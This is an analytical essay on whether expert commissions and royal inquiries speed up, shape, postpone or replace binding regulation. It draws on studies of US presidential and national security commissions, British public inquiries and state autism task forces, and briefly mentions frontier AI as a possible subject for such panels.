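# Expert commissions and binding technology regulation: do they delay it or enable it?

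## What expert commissions are and how to tell whether one delayed a law

An expert commission is a temporary panel that a government or legislature appoints to study a question and report on it. It cannot make rules itself. *The lost world of royal commissions*, an essay from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, traces the British version to 1085, when William I ordered the survey that became the Domesday Book. Modern governments appoint panels after disasters and scandals, and when a new technology raises questions that ministers and legislators do not feel able to settle. Governments now face the choice of whether to appoint panels on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

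Harold Wilson, the British prime minister who set up ten royal commissions, complained that they "take minutes and waste years". But the American political scientist Jordan Tama argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that panels politicians create to escape pressure often end up driving reform. Each view fits some cases, and the same sequence of dates can often support either.

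### What counts as a commission

Tama strictly defines a commission as a temporary panel of two or more people, at least one of them a private citizen, that has only informal advisory power and must report within four years. He excludes the American panels on military base closures because the president and Congress had to accept or reject their lists as a whole, which gave the panels a power that ordinary advisers lack.

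Three other kinds of body are easy to confuse with a commission. A legislative committee consists of lawmakers, who can write a bill and send it to a vote. Despite its name, the British Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both Houses, was closer to this than to an expert commission. A standing regulator is a permanent agency with legal power to issue binding rules in its field. Australia's competition regulator is also called a commission, as the Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *What is a royal commission?* points out, but it has continuing powers and does not dissolve after a report. A permanent scientific advisory body, such as the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, has no more power than a commission but has no end date. The US Congress can create advisory committees that last until it legislates to end them, according to the Congressional Research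 Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The end date matters because a temporary panel gives lawmakers a particular report to wait for.

The main kinds of expert commission are these:

- US presidential commissions, which the President creates by directive and which report to the President.
- US congressional commissions, which Congress creates, whose members lawmakers appoint in whole or part, and which report to Congress.
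- Royal commissions in Britain and other Commonwealth countries, which the government appoints in the name of the Crown.
- Agency task forces, which a department sets up, usually on a smaller scale and with a narrower brief.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts over 170 commissions that Congress has created since 1989, but some of them existed only to organise an anniversary. In the 2017 edition, 15 of the 107 commissions counted up to 2016 were of that kind.

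Commissions also vary in their powers. An Australian royal commission can summon witnesses, demand documents and have a witness who fails to appear arrested, as Tjandra describes in *From Fact Finding to Truth-Telling* (2022). These powers are for gathering evidence, but the commission cannot impose duties on the industry it has investigated.

Tama also sorts commissions by origin. A crisis commission responds to a disaster or scandal, while an agenda commission advances a policy goal when there is no crisis. He finds that crisis commissions lead to more change.

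### Binding rules, voluntary guidelines and substitution

A binding rule is a statute, regulation, licence condition or order whose breach carries a legal penalty. Voluntary guidelines are published standards that no court or regulator can enforce on everyone the standards address. A funding agency, for example, may stop funding a laboratory that ignores its guidelines, but it can't enforce them on a company it has never funded.

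A document's label does not always settle whether it is binding. American agencies issue both legislative rules, which have the force of law, and guidance, which generally does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes two Environmental Protection Agency documents that a federal appeals court treated differently. In one, the agency told its staff to recommend certain limits in mining permits. The court would not review it because state authorities could ignore it and nobody could face enforcement under it. The other included a standard disclaimer that it was non-binding, but the court reviewed it anyway because it required state authorities to change the terms of air pollution permits.

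Substitution occurs when a study or voluntary guidelines take the place of a binding rule that was otherwise likely. Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter regulation, most of all when every company in an industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted, but not what legislatures later did. The economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (*Review of Economic Studies*) points the same way, since the possibility that firms will regulate themselves leads to delays in the model, though it also saves administrative costs.

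The hard part of the definition to prove is "otherwise likely". Anyone who alleges substitution has to show that a binding rule had a real chance of being adopted before the panel or the guidelines existed.

### Five steps from knowledge to enforcement

Regulation that begins with an expert commission goes through five steps: appointment, report, bill or proposed rule, enactment, and enforcement. Different people can stop the process at each step.

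Whoever creates a panel holds the power at the appointment stage. British ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, who chairs it and what it may examine, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025). A minister can therefore refuse an inquiry or set its scope to exclude an awkward question. Congress usually creates a commission by statute, so opponents can block one as they would any other bill. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that partisan disagreement had stalled the promised commission on the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol before it started.

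A government can dissolve a panel before it reports, as happened to four of the British royal commissions set up between 1945 and 2000. Members can also bring a panel to a halt. In 2010 a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, described the commission on the US financial crisis as "essentially disintegrating" after a majority of members refused to meet the reporting deadline in its statute. A split among a panel's members can also weaken its proposals. Only 11 of the 18 members of President Obama's fiscal commission backed its final proposals, and Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, lists that division among the reasons they were not enacted.

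A report becomes a bill only if someone sponsors it, and usually nobody has to sponsor it and Congress does not have to reply. In the United States, after a presidential advisory committee reports, the President must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). This duty does not apply to advisory committees created in other ways. In Britain, the government took four years to answer the 369 recommendations of the 1979 Royal Commission on Legal Services. A standing regulator can make this step much shorter because it can propose a rule under powers it already holds.

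Opponents of a regulation have the most chances to block it at the enactment stage. A contested bill in Congress needs sixty votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the President's signature. An agency rule doesn't need those votes, but the agency must generally publish a proposal and take public comments, and anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside. Congress can also cancel the rule through a faster procedure, in which both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval and the President signs it or Congress overrides the veto (US Department of Transportation, 2025).

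Enforcement depends on an agency's priorities and the budget legislators give it. Stark and Yates stress in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design* that inquiries only advise, and that other bodies choose and carry out policy, usually after the inquiry has closed. Sir Brian Langstaff, the British judge who chaired the infected blood inquiry, however, kept it open after its final report to monitor what the government did with his recommendations. His terms of reference mentioned the adequacy of the government's response, and most chairs have no such clause to rely on.

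### Why the order of events proves little

A single event often leads to both an expert report and a law, so a law that follows a report may not have resulted from it. For example, after a disaster frightens the public, a minister may appoint a panel while legislators start drafting a law. If the panel finishes first, its report will precede the law even if no legislator read it.

Politicians also choose when to appoint a panel, so comparing crises that had one with crises that did not is an unreliable way to tell whether panels delay laws. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of British data, treats appointing an inquiry after a crisis as a political decision by people whose own careers may be at stake. Crises that lead to inquiries are therefore likely to differ from others in ways that also affect whether a law passes.

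Tama's research shows how much work it takes to tell whether a commission made a difference. *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, a chapter of that research, compares 51 panels statistically. The comparison can show that some kinds of panel achieve more than others, but not that any panel caused a reform, since every case in the data had a panel. To establish cause, Tama uses case studies, and in particular insiders who can say what would have happened without the panel.

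Tama's best example is the commission that President George W. Bush set up in 2004 to examine intelligence failures on Iraqi weapons. It proposed a new national security service inside the FBI and a new national security post at the Justice Department, and within about a year the government had created versions of both. One Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission". A senior FBI official, whose agency had fought the change, gave the same account, which makes the claim more credible, though such testimony can be self-serving and memories shift. These reforms reorganised government, and Tama notes that such changes are easier to win than measures that affect most people's standard of living. The result may therefore not apply to rules that impose costs on an industry.

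The absence of a law is equally weak evidence that a report prevented one, because many proposals fail with or without a commission. In 1999 a royal commission recommended largely free long-term care for the elderly. Tony Blair's government rejected the recommendation, mainly because of the cost, but Scotland adopted the approach. Both governments had received the same report, so it is hard to blame the report for the refusal in London.

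The answer can also depend on when someone looks. In January 2001 an American commission on national security warned of a direct attack on US soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. That August, the commission would have looked like a failure. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's co-chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on its main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

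### Four outcomes and the evidence for each

Whether a commission delayed a law depends on what would have happened to the law if nobody had appointed the commission. Compared with that counterfactual, a commission can speed up a law, change its contents but not its date, postpone it, or replace it (substitution). It may also make no difference, which is the sensible assumption until there is evidence of one of the four effects.

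| Evidence | Speeds the law | Shapes a law already coming | Postpones the law | Replaces the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills or proposed rules before the appointment | None, or bills with no prospect of passing | A bill or rule on its way to adoption | A bill or rule on its way to adoption | A bill or rule on its way to adoption |
| Votes while the panel sits | No vote to defer | Work continues on the old timetable | Leaders put off votes until the report | Leaders put off votes and never reschedule them |
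| Text | The law copies the report | The pending bill changes to match the report | The law resembles the bill that was pending before the panel | No law; guidelines or further studies appear instead |
| Time from report to law | Short | Law passes about when people had expected it | Law passes, but well after the date first expected | Years pass without a law |

No single row settles a case. Even copied text can show only that drafters used the report, not whether the commission delayed the law. Panels also borrow from bills already in circulation, so a matching phrase may have come from the bill. Britain's Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure, which began work in 1977 and reported in 1981, directly influenced the Police and Criminal Evidence Act of 1984. Whether the Act came sooner or later than it would have without the commission depends on what ministers were ready to propose in 1977.

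The American intelligence reform of 2004 is a clearer case of a commission speeding up a law. The commission on the 11 September attacks published its proposals in July, and Congress passed the law that same year. Before the report, President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had opposed the main changes, so the commission could not have delayed a bill that was about to pass. The Homeland Security Act is a more mixed case. Congress had already passed the Patriot Act, a large counterterrorism law, in 2001 without a commission behind it, so further legislation was likely. But the decision to build a new department around the main proposal of the 2001 report looks like that commission's contribution.

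Postponement and replacement are the hardest to tell apart, because every replaced law looks postponed at first. If lawmakers really do wait for a commission, the study itself delays the law. Of the 33 British royal commissions since 1945 that reported, 20 took at least two years to produce a first report. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that the people who promised a law will have left office. During the seven years of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, which McKee and colleagues use as an example, Britain had five prime ministers, and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state.

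A minister's statement that a bill must wait for the commission's report is the most direct evidence of delay. It should be checked against the bill's voting record, because politicians who never meant to pass a bill can also say they are waiting for a study. If the bill had cleared a committee or one chamber before the commission was appointed, the wait probably delayed a law. If it had only a sponsor and a press release, it may not have passed even without the commission.

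## How often commission recommendations become law

To show that a single commission sped up or delayed a law, a researcher needs interviews, drafts and voting records. Researchers who compare many commissions usually use a simpler measure, how often governments act on their recommendations. The results range from 10% to more than 80%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Among the main studies, only one, on autism insurance laws in the American states, tests whether governments that received a recommendation were more likely to pass the law.

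### American presidential commissions

The political scientist Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count in *Presidential Advisory Commissions* (1975), which followed the government's response to 99 commissions from the Truman presidency to the end of Nixon's first term. Later writers disagree about what he found. Tama writes that the president's administration or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. Moore (1985) puts the share at over two-thirds in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

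*Commissions and Public Land Policies* (Hagenstein, 1977) explains most of the disagreement by reporting two figures from the part of Wolanin's book that Tama and Moore also cite. Presidents supported major recommendations from 68% of the commissions, by sending a message, introducing legislation or taking administrative action, and the government carried out major recommendations from 58%. Moore's "over two-thirds" looks like the figure for presidential support, and Tama's "roughly half" looks like a loose rounding of 58%. The best reading of Wolanin is therefore 58%, but that isn't the share of commissions that led to a law, because it also includes changes that agencies made under powers they already had.

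Tutchings studied more than 100 commissions in *Rhetoric and Reality* (1979). Moore uses his data to tabulate the 51 commissions that presidents from Truman to Ford supported. Congress enacted legislation after more than 80% of these, and only 12% led to no action. Over the same period, Congress passed 46% of all domestic presidential initiatives, so Moore concludes that a commission's endorsement makes a proposal much easier to pass. But if those 51 were the only commissions in Tutchings's study with presidential support, about 42 out of more than 100 led to legislation, which is at most 42%.

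Tutchings also found that commissions contributed much less to policy over time, as their membership broadened beyond the government officials and corporate leaders who had typically dominated them. Broader panels may have found it harder to agree, but presidents' interest in commissions also changed in those years, so the decline may have had other causes.

### The selection problem

Moore's comparison does not account for how presidents choose which recommendations to support. Suppose 100 commissions report, presidents back the proposals of 40, and Congress passes 80% of those and none of the others. The success rate is then 80% among the proposals with a president's backing but 32% across all 100 reports.

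Even the 32% does not measure the commissions' effect, because it would be the same whether or not the laws would have passed without them. If presidents backed only proposals that already had enough votes, all 32 laws would have passed anyway and the commissions had no effect. If 20 would have passed anyway, the commissions added 12 laws, or 12 percentage points.

Selection alone could also produce the gap between 80% and 46%, even if commissions had no influence on Congress. For example, Congress might pass 90% of popular proposals and 20% of contested ones, whether or not a commission has endorsed them. If 37% of all presidential initiatives are popular, about 46% of them will pass. If presidents are choosier about which commission proposals they back, and 86% of those are popular, about 80% of the backed proposals will pass.

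Counting the recommendations that become law can overstate a commission's influence, as in a New Deal case that Hagenstein describes. In 1936 Franklin Roosevelt gave a committee on farm tenancy two and a half months to report, and suggested that it consult Senator John Bankhead and Representative Marvin Jones, who were already working on the problem. Congress passed the Bankhead-Jones Farm Tenant Act the next year. This would count as a complete success for the committee, but an observer whom Hagenstein quotes credited the committee with the Act only "in part, at least".

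Commissions can also look weaker than they are because of the problems they are given. Presidents sometimes give a commission a problem they would rather avoid, and Hagenstein thinks the record looks better without those commissions. If Congress is deadlocked on an issue, a commission that gets one proposal in ten enacted may have achieved a good deal, because Congress might otherwise have enacted none.

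Counts of adopted recommendations also miss the laws that commissions help to stop. In the mid-1960s some members of Congress wanted legislation against the harmful effects of automation. Lyndon Johnson appointed a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which found that automation does not reduce the total number of jobs. Moore, who thought the proposed legislation would have done damage, credits the commission with helping to defuse the issue. He gives no evidence that the legislation was likely to pass, so the case does not show that the commission took the place of a law.

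### Which commissions have more influence

Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. As far as he knew, this was the first statistical test of what gives a commission influence. He expected a commission to have more influence if it followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created it, and if its mandate was narrow. He also tested a rival explanation, that expert panels have more influence than other commissions.

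Tama measured a panel's influence by whether the government adopted its main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years, and by ratings from interviews. He asked 209 commissioners, staff members and officials to score a panel's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median panel scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

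The statistical tests supported all three of Tama's expectations. He argues that most commissions get their influence more from political credibility than from specialised knowledge. When respected members of both parties sign the same report, politicians on both sides can support its proposals without seeming to give in to their opponents. More than two-thirds of the panels he studied were unanimous. A narrow mandate makes agreement easier, and the executive branch can set up a panel quickly, while people still remember the crisis. Congress is slower, yet it created 29 of the 45 national security panels established between 1993 and 2011, the year Tama published his count.

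*Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, reports that governments implemented on average about half the recommendations of commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis. Commissions created without a crisis generally had about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted. This gap of nearly 20 points combines the effects of a crisis and executive appointment, and the two figures may not use the same standard of success.

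Tama later extended the data to January 2009 in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013). In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, an article that uses the longer dataset, he adds that commissions can help presidents assert power over agencies, because many of the reforms they inspire centralise policymaking. Presidents have their own reasons to push such reforms through, which may not apply to a costly rule on private companies.

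Other scholars of national security discussed Tama's book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), and one of them, Loch Johnson, objected to the ratings. Between two and twenty people rated each panel, with a median of six. A commission on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored 2.78, although Johnson believed it had quietly brought about several changes inside the agencies. Johnson was not neutral, since he had been an assistant to that commission's chairman, but a score based on six people's opinions is imprecise. Tama replied that officials would have taken behind-the-scenes influence into account in their ratings.

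The link with crises is harder to interpret than the ratings, because a disaster pushes a government to act with or without a panel. Tama accepts that other people had already proposed most of what commissions recommend, but argues that a unanimous report gives an old idea the political support it lacked. The statistics alone cannot show this, but his case studies support it for some reforms.

### The sceptics

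Several scholars think commissions rarely change anything. The law professor Mark Fenster described their influence as ranging "from marginal to nil". Kenneth Kitts studied five national security panels and concluded that they help presidents deflect criticism and keep control of policy. Tama agrees that presidents often appoint panels for those reasons, but his finding about crises suggests that a president's motive does not determine what happens after the report.

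The strongest figures on the sceptical side come from the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007), who spent two years tracking what happened to the proposals in a dozen unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism agencies between 1991 and 2001. The studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government took no action on 268 of them (79%) and fully implemented 35 (about 10%). According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the neglected proposals included improvements to information sharing and human intelligence, where the attacks of 11 September exposed serious weaknesses.

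Tama gave two reasons why his results differed from Zegart's. First, she asked whether agencies implemented a recommendation, while he asked only whether the government adopted it, since a commission has usually disbanded before implementation begins. Second, no major crisis in the 1990s pressured the government to reform its intelligence agencies.

The difference in standards can explain only part of the gap. If Zegart had counted every proposal that led to any action as adopted, her rate would be 21%, still below the 31% for Tama's commissions without a crisis. Her choice of studies may explain more of it, since they included the FBI's own strategic plan and reports by private research institutes, which lack the bipartisan standing that Tama thinks gives commissions their influence. She also counted every recommendation on intelligence reform, while Tama counted only each panel's main ones.

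### Why the counts differ

| Source of the count | What it covers | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanin, in Hagenstein | US presidential commissions, 1945–1973 | Government carries out major recommendations | 58% of commissions |
| Tutchings, in Moore | 51 commissions that presidents supported | Congress enacts legislation | Over 80% of commissions |
| Tama, in FDD | National security commissions that the executive created after a crisis | Government implements a recommendation | About half of recommendations |
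| Tama, in FDD | National security commissions without a crisis | Government fully adopts a recommendation | About 31% of recommendations |
| Zegart | 12 studies of intelligence and counterterrorism agencies, 1991–2001 | Agencies fully implement a recommendation | About 10% of recommendations |

Some of these studies count commissions and others count recommendations, which makes a large difference. Suppose a commission makes eight recommendations, each with a 10% chance of adoption, as in Zegart's data. If the chances are independent, the probability that the government adopts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, which is almost exactly Wolanin's figure. Real recommendations often pass or fail together, so the example is rough, but it shows how Wolanin and Zegart could both be right about commissions with similar influence.

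A count of recommendations also gives minor and major ones equal weight. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations, of which 18 ask agencies to cooperate or do more research and two ask for binding rules on an industry. If the government accepts only the 18, the panel's adoption rate is 90%, but the industry has no new duties. Wolanin and Tama avoid most of this problem by counting only important recommendations, but someone must decide which ones are important. Hagenstein adds that panels often use vague wording to reach unanimity, and officials can more easily say that they have carried out a vague proposal.

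The result also depends on how long a researcher tracks a commission's effects. Moore traces the civil rights legislation of the 1960s to a committee that Truman had appointed nearly twenty years earlier, a connection that Tama's two-year limit would miss. A longer period catches slow effects, but it also gives other people and events more time to bring about the same law.

Governments can also reverse a reform after researchers have counted it as implemented. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. No crisis prompted it, but its staff drafted legislation for 54 of the recommendations, and Congress put 22 provisions into its annual defence bill nine months later. Within two years the government had fully or partly implemented 58% of the recommendations. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on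 Implementation* (2025) puts full implementation at 35%, down from 48% a year earlier, after staff cuts and the loss of stable leadership at key agencies. In the same month, FDD's memo on the commission put the share implemented at three-quarters. Partial implementation probably explains much of the difference, since the annual report classes another 34% as nearing implementation. FDD houses the project that continues the commission's work, so it has an interest in the outcome, though it still reported the decline.

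### Inquiries in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Hagenstein thought that British royal commissions had a better record than American commissions, partly because the Crown appointed them, which put some distance between them and the head of government. The 1832 royal commission on the poor laws, for example, led to the Poor Law Amendment Act two years later. He acknowledged that modern readers might think the commission's advice was wrong. A high adoption rate doesn't show that a commission's advice was good.

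Michael Mintrom and colleagues reviewed Australian royal commissions from 1970 to 2019 and summarised the results in The Conversation. They found that influential commissions defined the problem clearly, worked with advocates and made recommendations that governments could carry out. The royal commission on the 2009 bushfires in Victoria held 26 community consultations, and the state government accepted all but one of its recommendations and committed more than A$900 million to them. The commission on child sexual abuse made 409 recommendations in 2017, and the federal government reports on progress every year. The aged care commission made 148 recommendations, but its members disagreed on several, which gave the government more freedom to choose among them.

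These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that accepts a recommendation has only made a promise, and a law may not follow. Thirty years after the 1991 royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody, much Australian commentary was about the lack of progress. The three habits come from commissions that succeeded, but unsuccessful ones may have had them too.

A later emergency sometimes shows whether a government carried out an inquiry's advice. After the commission on the 2003 SARS outbreak, Ontario changed its public health law to give its chief medical officer more independence and the power to issue directives. Officials credited the commission's reforms with helping the province respond to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. In Britain, Sir Michael Pitt's review of the 2007 floods led to a joint flood forecasting centre, which gave early warning of the severe storms of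 2013 and 2014. When another large earthquake struck in 2016, officials in Wellington used a building inspection system that New Zealand had developed after the Christchurch earthquake inquiry.

All of these inquiries followed disasters, so they fit Tama's finding about crises. Most of the evidence for their influence comes from people who ran the inquiries or carried out the reforms, although emergency services and other outsiders often agreed with them. The reforms mostly concerned the work of public agencies. Pitt's staff costed their proposals and wrote an implementation guide so that officials would find it hard to refuse. This helps get recommendations adopted, but it favours practical improvements over proposals that powerful groups would fight.

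### Autism insurance laws in the American states

*"Blue Ribbon" Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2015) is the closest study to a test of whether a recommendation leads to a binding rule. It examines task forces that American states set up between 2001 and 2010 to study autism insurance mandates, laws that require health insurers to cover treatment for autism. The states were considering the same kind of law, and the outcome studied was a statute that imposed costs on an industry.

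Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty found that a task force's recommendation made a state much more likely to adopt a mandate. Once they controlled for the recommendation, neither the insurance industry nor autism advocacy groups directly influenced adoption.

Both sides still influenced whether a state formed a task force and what it recommended, and the industry appears to have had more influence than the public groups. If insurers persuade a task force not to recommend a mandate and the legislature follows its advice, the insurers have affected the law through the task force, but an analysis that holds the recommendation constant will show no direct effect of their lobbying.

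The selection problem is smaller here than in the national counts, but it remains. States whose legislators already favour a mandate may be more likely to create a task force and to choose members who will support the mandate, in which case the recommendation partly reflects votes that already existed. The results also concern a single issue, a mandate that would benefit families of autistic children, and legislators may find it harder to vote against these families than against the supporters of most industry regulation.

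Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty expected weaker groups to welcome task forces as a way to get their issue onto the agenda. They expected powerful groups to oppose a reform-minded task force at first, then use it to hinder change once it existed. The insurers' influence over recommendations is consistent with that, and it means a task force can help pass or block a law, depending on who persuades its members.

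## How appointing a commission can take the pressure off lawmakers

A panel can affect a law before it recommends anything, because the appointment gives politicians something to announce and a reason to wait. The British call this kicking the ball into the long grass. The full mechanism has five steps:

1. A disaster, a scandal or a new technology leads the public to demand action.
2. The government appoints a panel.
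3. Legislators put off votes until the panel reports.
4. The press and the public lose interest while they wait.
5. Opponents of the law use the time to organise.

Of these steps, researchers have most thoroughly studied why governments appoint panels and whether interest then fades faster, mostly with British data. The evidence that legislators put off votes comes from individual cases. It is clearest when a statute imposes the delay, as when Congress in 1998 froze new rules on derivatives, a type of financial contract, while officials studied these contracts. It is harder to show that a panel helps opponents organise. Insurers appear to have influenced what the American autism task forces recommended, and tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research while fighting regulation. But a threatened industry will organise with or without a panel, so neither example shows that a panel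 made the opponents stronger.

### When ministers appoint inquiries

Britain had a record 27 public inquiries under way in December 2025, according to *How can the government ensure inquiries are set up to succeed?* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025). Governments still refuse most requests for one. To study how they choose, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan searched national newspapers from 1984 to 2003 for events that led someone to call for an inquiry. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, he reports 620 issues that never got one. Governments appointed inquiries in 6.6% of all the cases, which implies about 44.

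Because inquiries are rare, he compared them with a random sample of the issues on which the government refused one, then corrected the statistics for the sampling. For each case he recorded the amount of newspaper coverage and how close to the minister the blame fell. He also accounted for the government's popularity, election timing, the prime minister of the day and whether the government had already refused an inquiry.

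Blame, media coverage and popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. Heavy coverage made an inquiry more likely, which supports the first two steps of the mechanism. Thomas and Cooper (2020), in *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment of UK public inquiries*, suggest that an event attracts this attention when people can identify with the victims, see what went wrong and find someone to blame.

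Ministers were less likely to appoint an inquiry when the blame fell on them. The long-grass theory predicts the opposite, since if inquiries reliably took the pressure off, the ministers under most pressure should have been the keenest to appoint one. Their reluctance suggests that they feared what an inquiry might find. However, the study covers only inquiries into past events, and a minister who appoints a panel on a new technology usually has less to hide.

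### Whether attention and blame fade

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested whether an appointment makes the press lose interest. He set out the claim as an equation:

coverage = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × inquiry + β₃ × (inquiry × time)

Here "inquiry" is 1 if the government appointed one and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures how coverage changes over time, and β₃ measures how much that change differs after an appointment. If inquiries push a story out of the news, β₃ should be negative.

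One study counted articles in two newspapers over the eight weeks after each of 40 British events, 18 with an inquiry and 22 without. Coverage fell steeply in both groups, with no statistically significant difference in how fast it fell (p = 0.229).

His early results seemed to support the long-grass claim, because coverage of events with an inquiry dropped more sharply in the first few weeks. But governments tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage early on with or without an inquiry. When he compared events that started with similar coverage, the effect disappeared. He thinks other observers may have made the same mistake, which would explain why so many people believe the claim.

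The study covered only 18 inquiries, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also stopped at eight weeks, while many panels last for years. But *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, his 2020 review of the research, also found no support for an effect on the amount of coverage.

The results are consistent with another kind of delay. Most of the drop in coverage came in the first two or three weeks, so a panel could delay regulation by giving legislators a reason to hold the vote after interest has faded, even if it does not make interest fade faster. This matters most for bills that were already far advanced when the panel was appointed, because few bills could pass within three weeks.

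Appointing an inquiry also does little to protect a minister from blame. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, gave 237 British people a news story about a dangerous arthritis drug, modelled on a real case from the 1980s. Some of them also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. These readers held the minister about as responsible as the others did (p = 0.95).

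*Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments in the United States that compared a president who acts directly with one who hands the problem to a commission. Approval did not differ significantly between the two, and respondents did not expect the commission's policies to work better than the president's own.

Miller and Reeves conclude that presidents can use commissions to look active and avoid a backlash for inaction. Their results support this, since a president who appoints a commission seems to lose little approval by not acting. But the people surveyed were reacting to an announcement, and they might be less patient after two years without a law. The results also do not explain why ministers care so much about whether to appoint an inquiry if the public hardly reacts to the appointment. The most likely reason is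 that the risk to ministers comes later, from the report.

### President Johnson's automation commission

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that machines would cause mass unemployment. Unemployment averaged 5.7% in 1963, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted a 35-hour week to spread the work among more people. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that automated production would need fewer and fewer workers and called for a guaranteed income.

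Johnson had already told Congress in January that he opposed the 35-hour week because it would raise costs and spread existing jobs among more workers without creating new ones. He proposed a milder law that would let committees raise overtime pay in industries where long hours kept employers from hiring. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the union leader Walter Reuther, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., and the economist Robert Solow.

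The commission reported in early 1966. It concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but that overall unemployment depends mainly on how fast total spending grows. For example, if output per worker rises by 3% a year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, spending has to grow by about 4.5% a year, after inflation, to keep unemployment steady. If spending grows by only 3%, unemployment rises and people blame the machines, although faster spending growth would have prevented the rise.

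The commission did not think displaced workers could look after themselves. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and urged Congress to consider a guaranteed minimum income.

Congress never enacted the 35-hour week or Johnson's overtime plan. In 1966 it extended the main federal law on wages and hours to millions more workers but did not change the 40-hour week or the standard overtime rate. By 1968 the AFL-CIO accepted in its policy platform that technological change was inevitable and usually desirable, according to Wolanin. Moore quotes Wolanin as evidence that the commission had calmed the debate.

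The commission probably did not stop a law that was about to pass. The president had rejected the unions' main demand seven months before the commission existed. The overtime plan had a better chance because he supported it, but the case for it weakened as unemployment fell from an average of 4.5% in 1965, before the commission reported, to 3.8% in 1966. The unions might well have dropped the issue even without a commission.

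There is also a good case that calming the demand was right. Unemployment fell as the commission's theory predicted, because a large tax cut in 1964 and then the Vietnam War raised spending even as companies kept automating. A compulsory shorter work week would have raised employers' costs to solve a problem that higher spending was already solving. The evidence at the time could not show what later machines would do, but it gave Congress little reason to restrict the machines of 1966.

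The case is weaker for the workers who had lost their jobs. High total employment did not help a miner or factory worker whose trade had disappeared, and Congress did not fund a large programme of public jobs until 1971. Politicians could accept the commission's reassuring findings while ignoring its expensive recommendations.

Moore gives a similar example from the 1950s, when an organised lobby of First World War veterans demanded much larger pensions. Refusing such a popular group was politically dangerous, so President Eisenhower appointed a commission. It persuaded the public that the demands were unreasonable, which took pressure off the politicians resisting them.

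### Panels that escape their creators

Politicians keep a good deal of control over the panels they appoint. British ministers choose an inquiry's chair and scope. They also control its resources and can ignore its recommendations, according to Flinders (2024) in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*. But a panel that seems too friendly to the government does little to help them. In a second experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan showed people either an inquiry report or a politician's speech about the same drug scandal. They rated the credibility of a critical report at 6.22 on a ten-point scale. A report that cleared the government scored 4.13, close to the 3.85 for a minister's speech in his own defence.

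He found the same pattern in the inquiry by Lord Hutton, a senior judge, into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. Commentators praised Hutton's independence while he took evidence, then ridiculed him when his 2004 report largely cleared Tony Blair's government. Voters' opinions of Blair hardly changed.

A critical report can harm the politician who commissioned it without leading to a law. After riots in Detroit in 1967, Johnson appointed a commission under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its report blamed white society for the conditions in black neighbourhoods and implied that Johnson's social programmes were not working. Tama calls this a "runaway commission", one that escapes its creator's control. The report sold more than two million copies, but Tama finds that it led to no significant change in policy.

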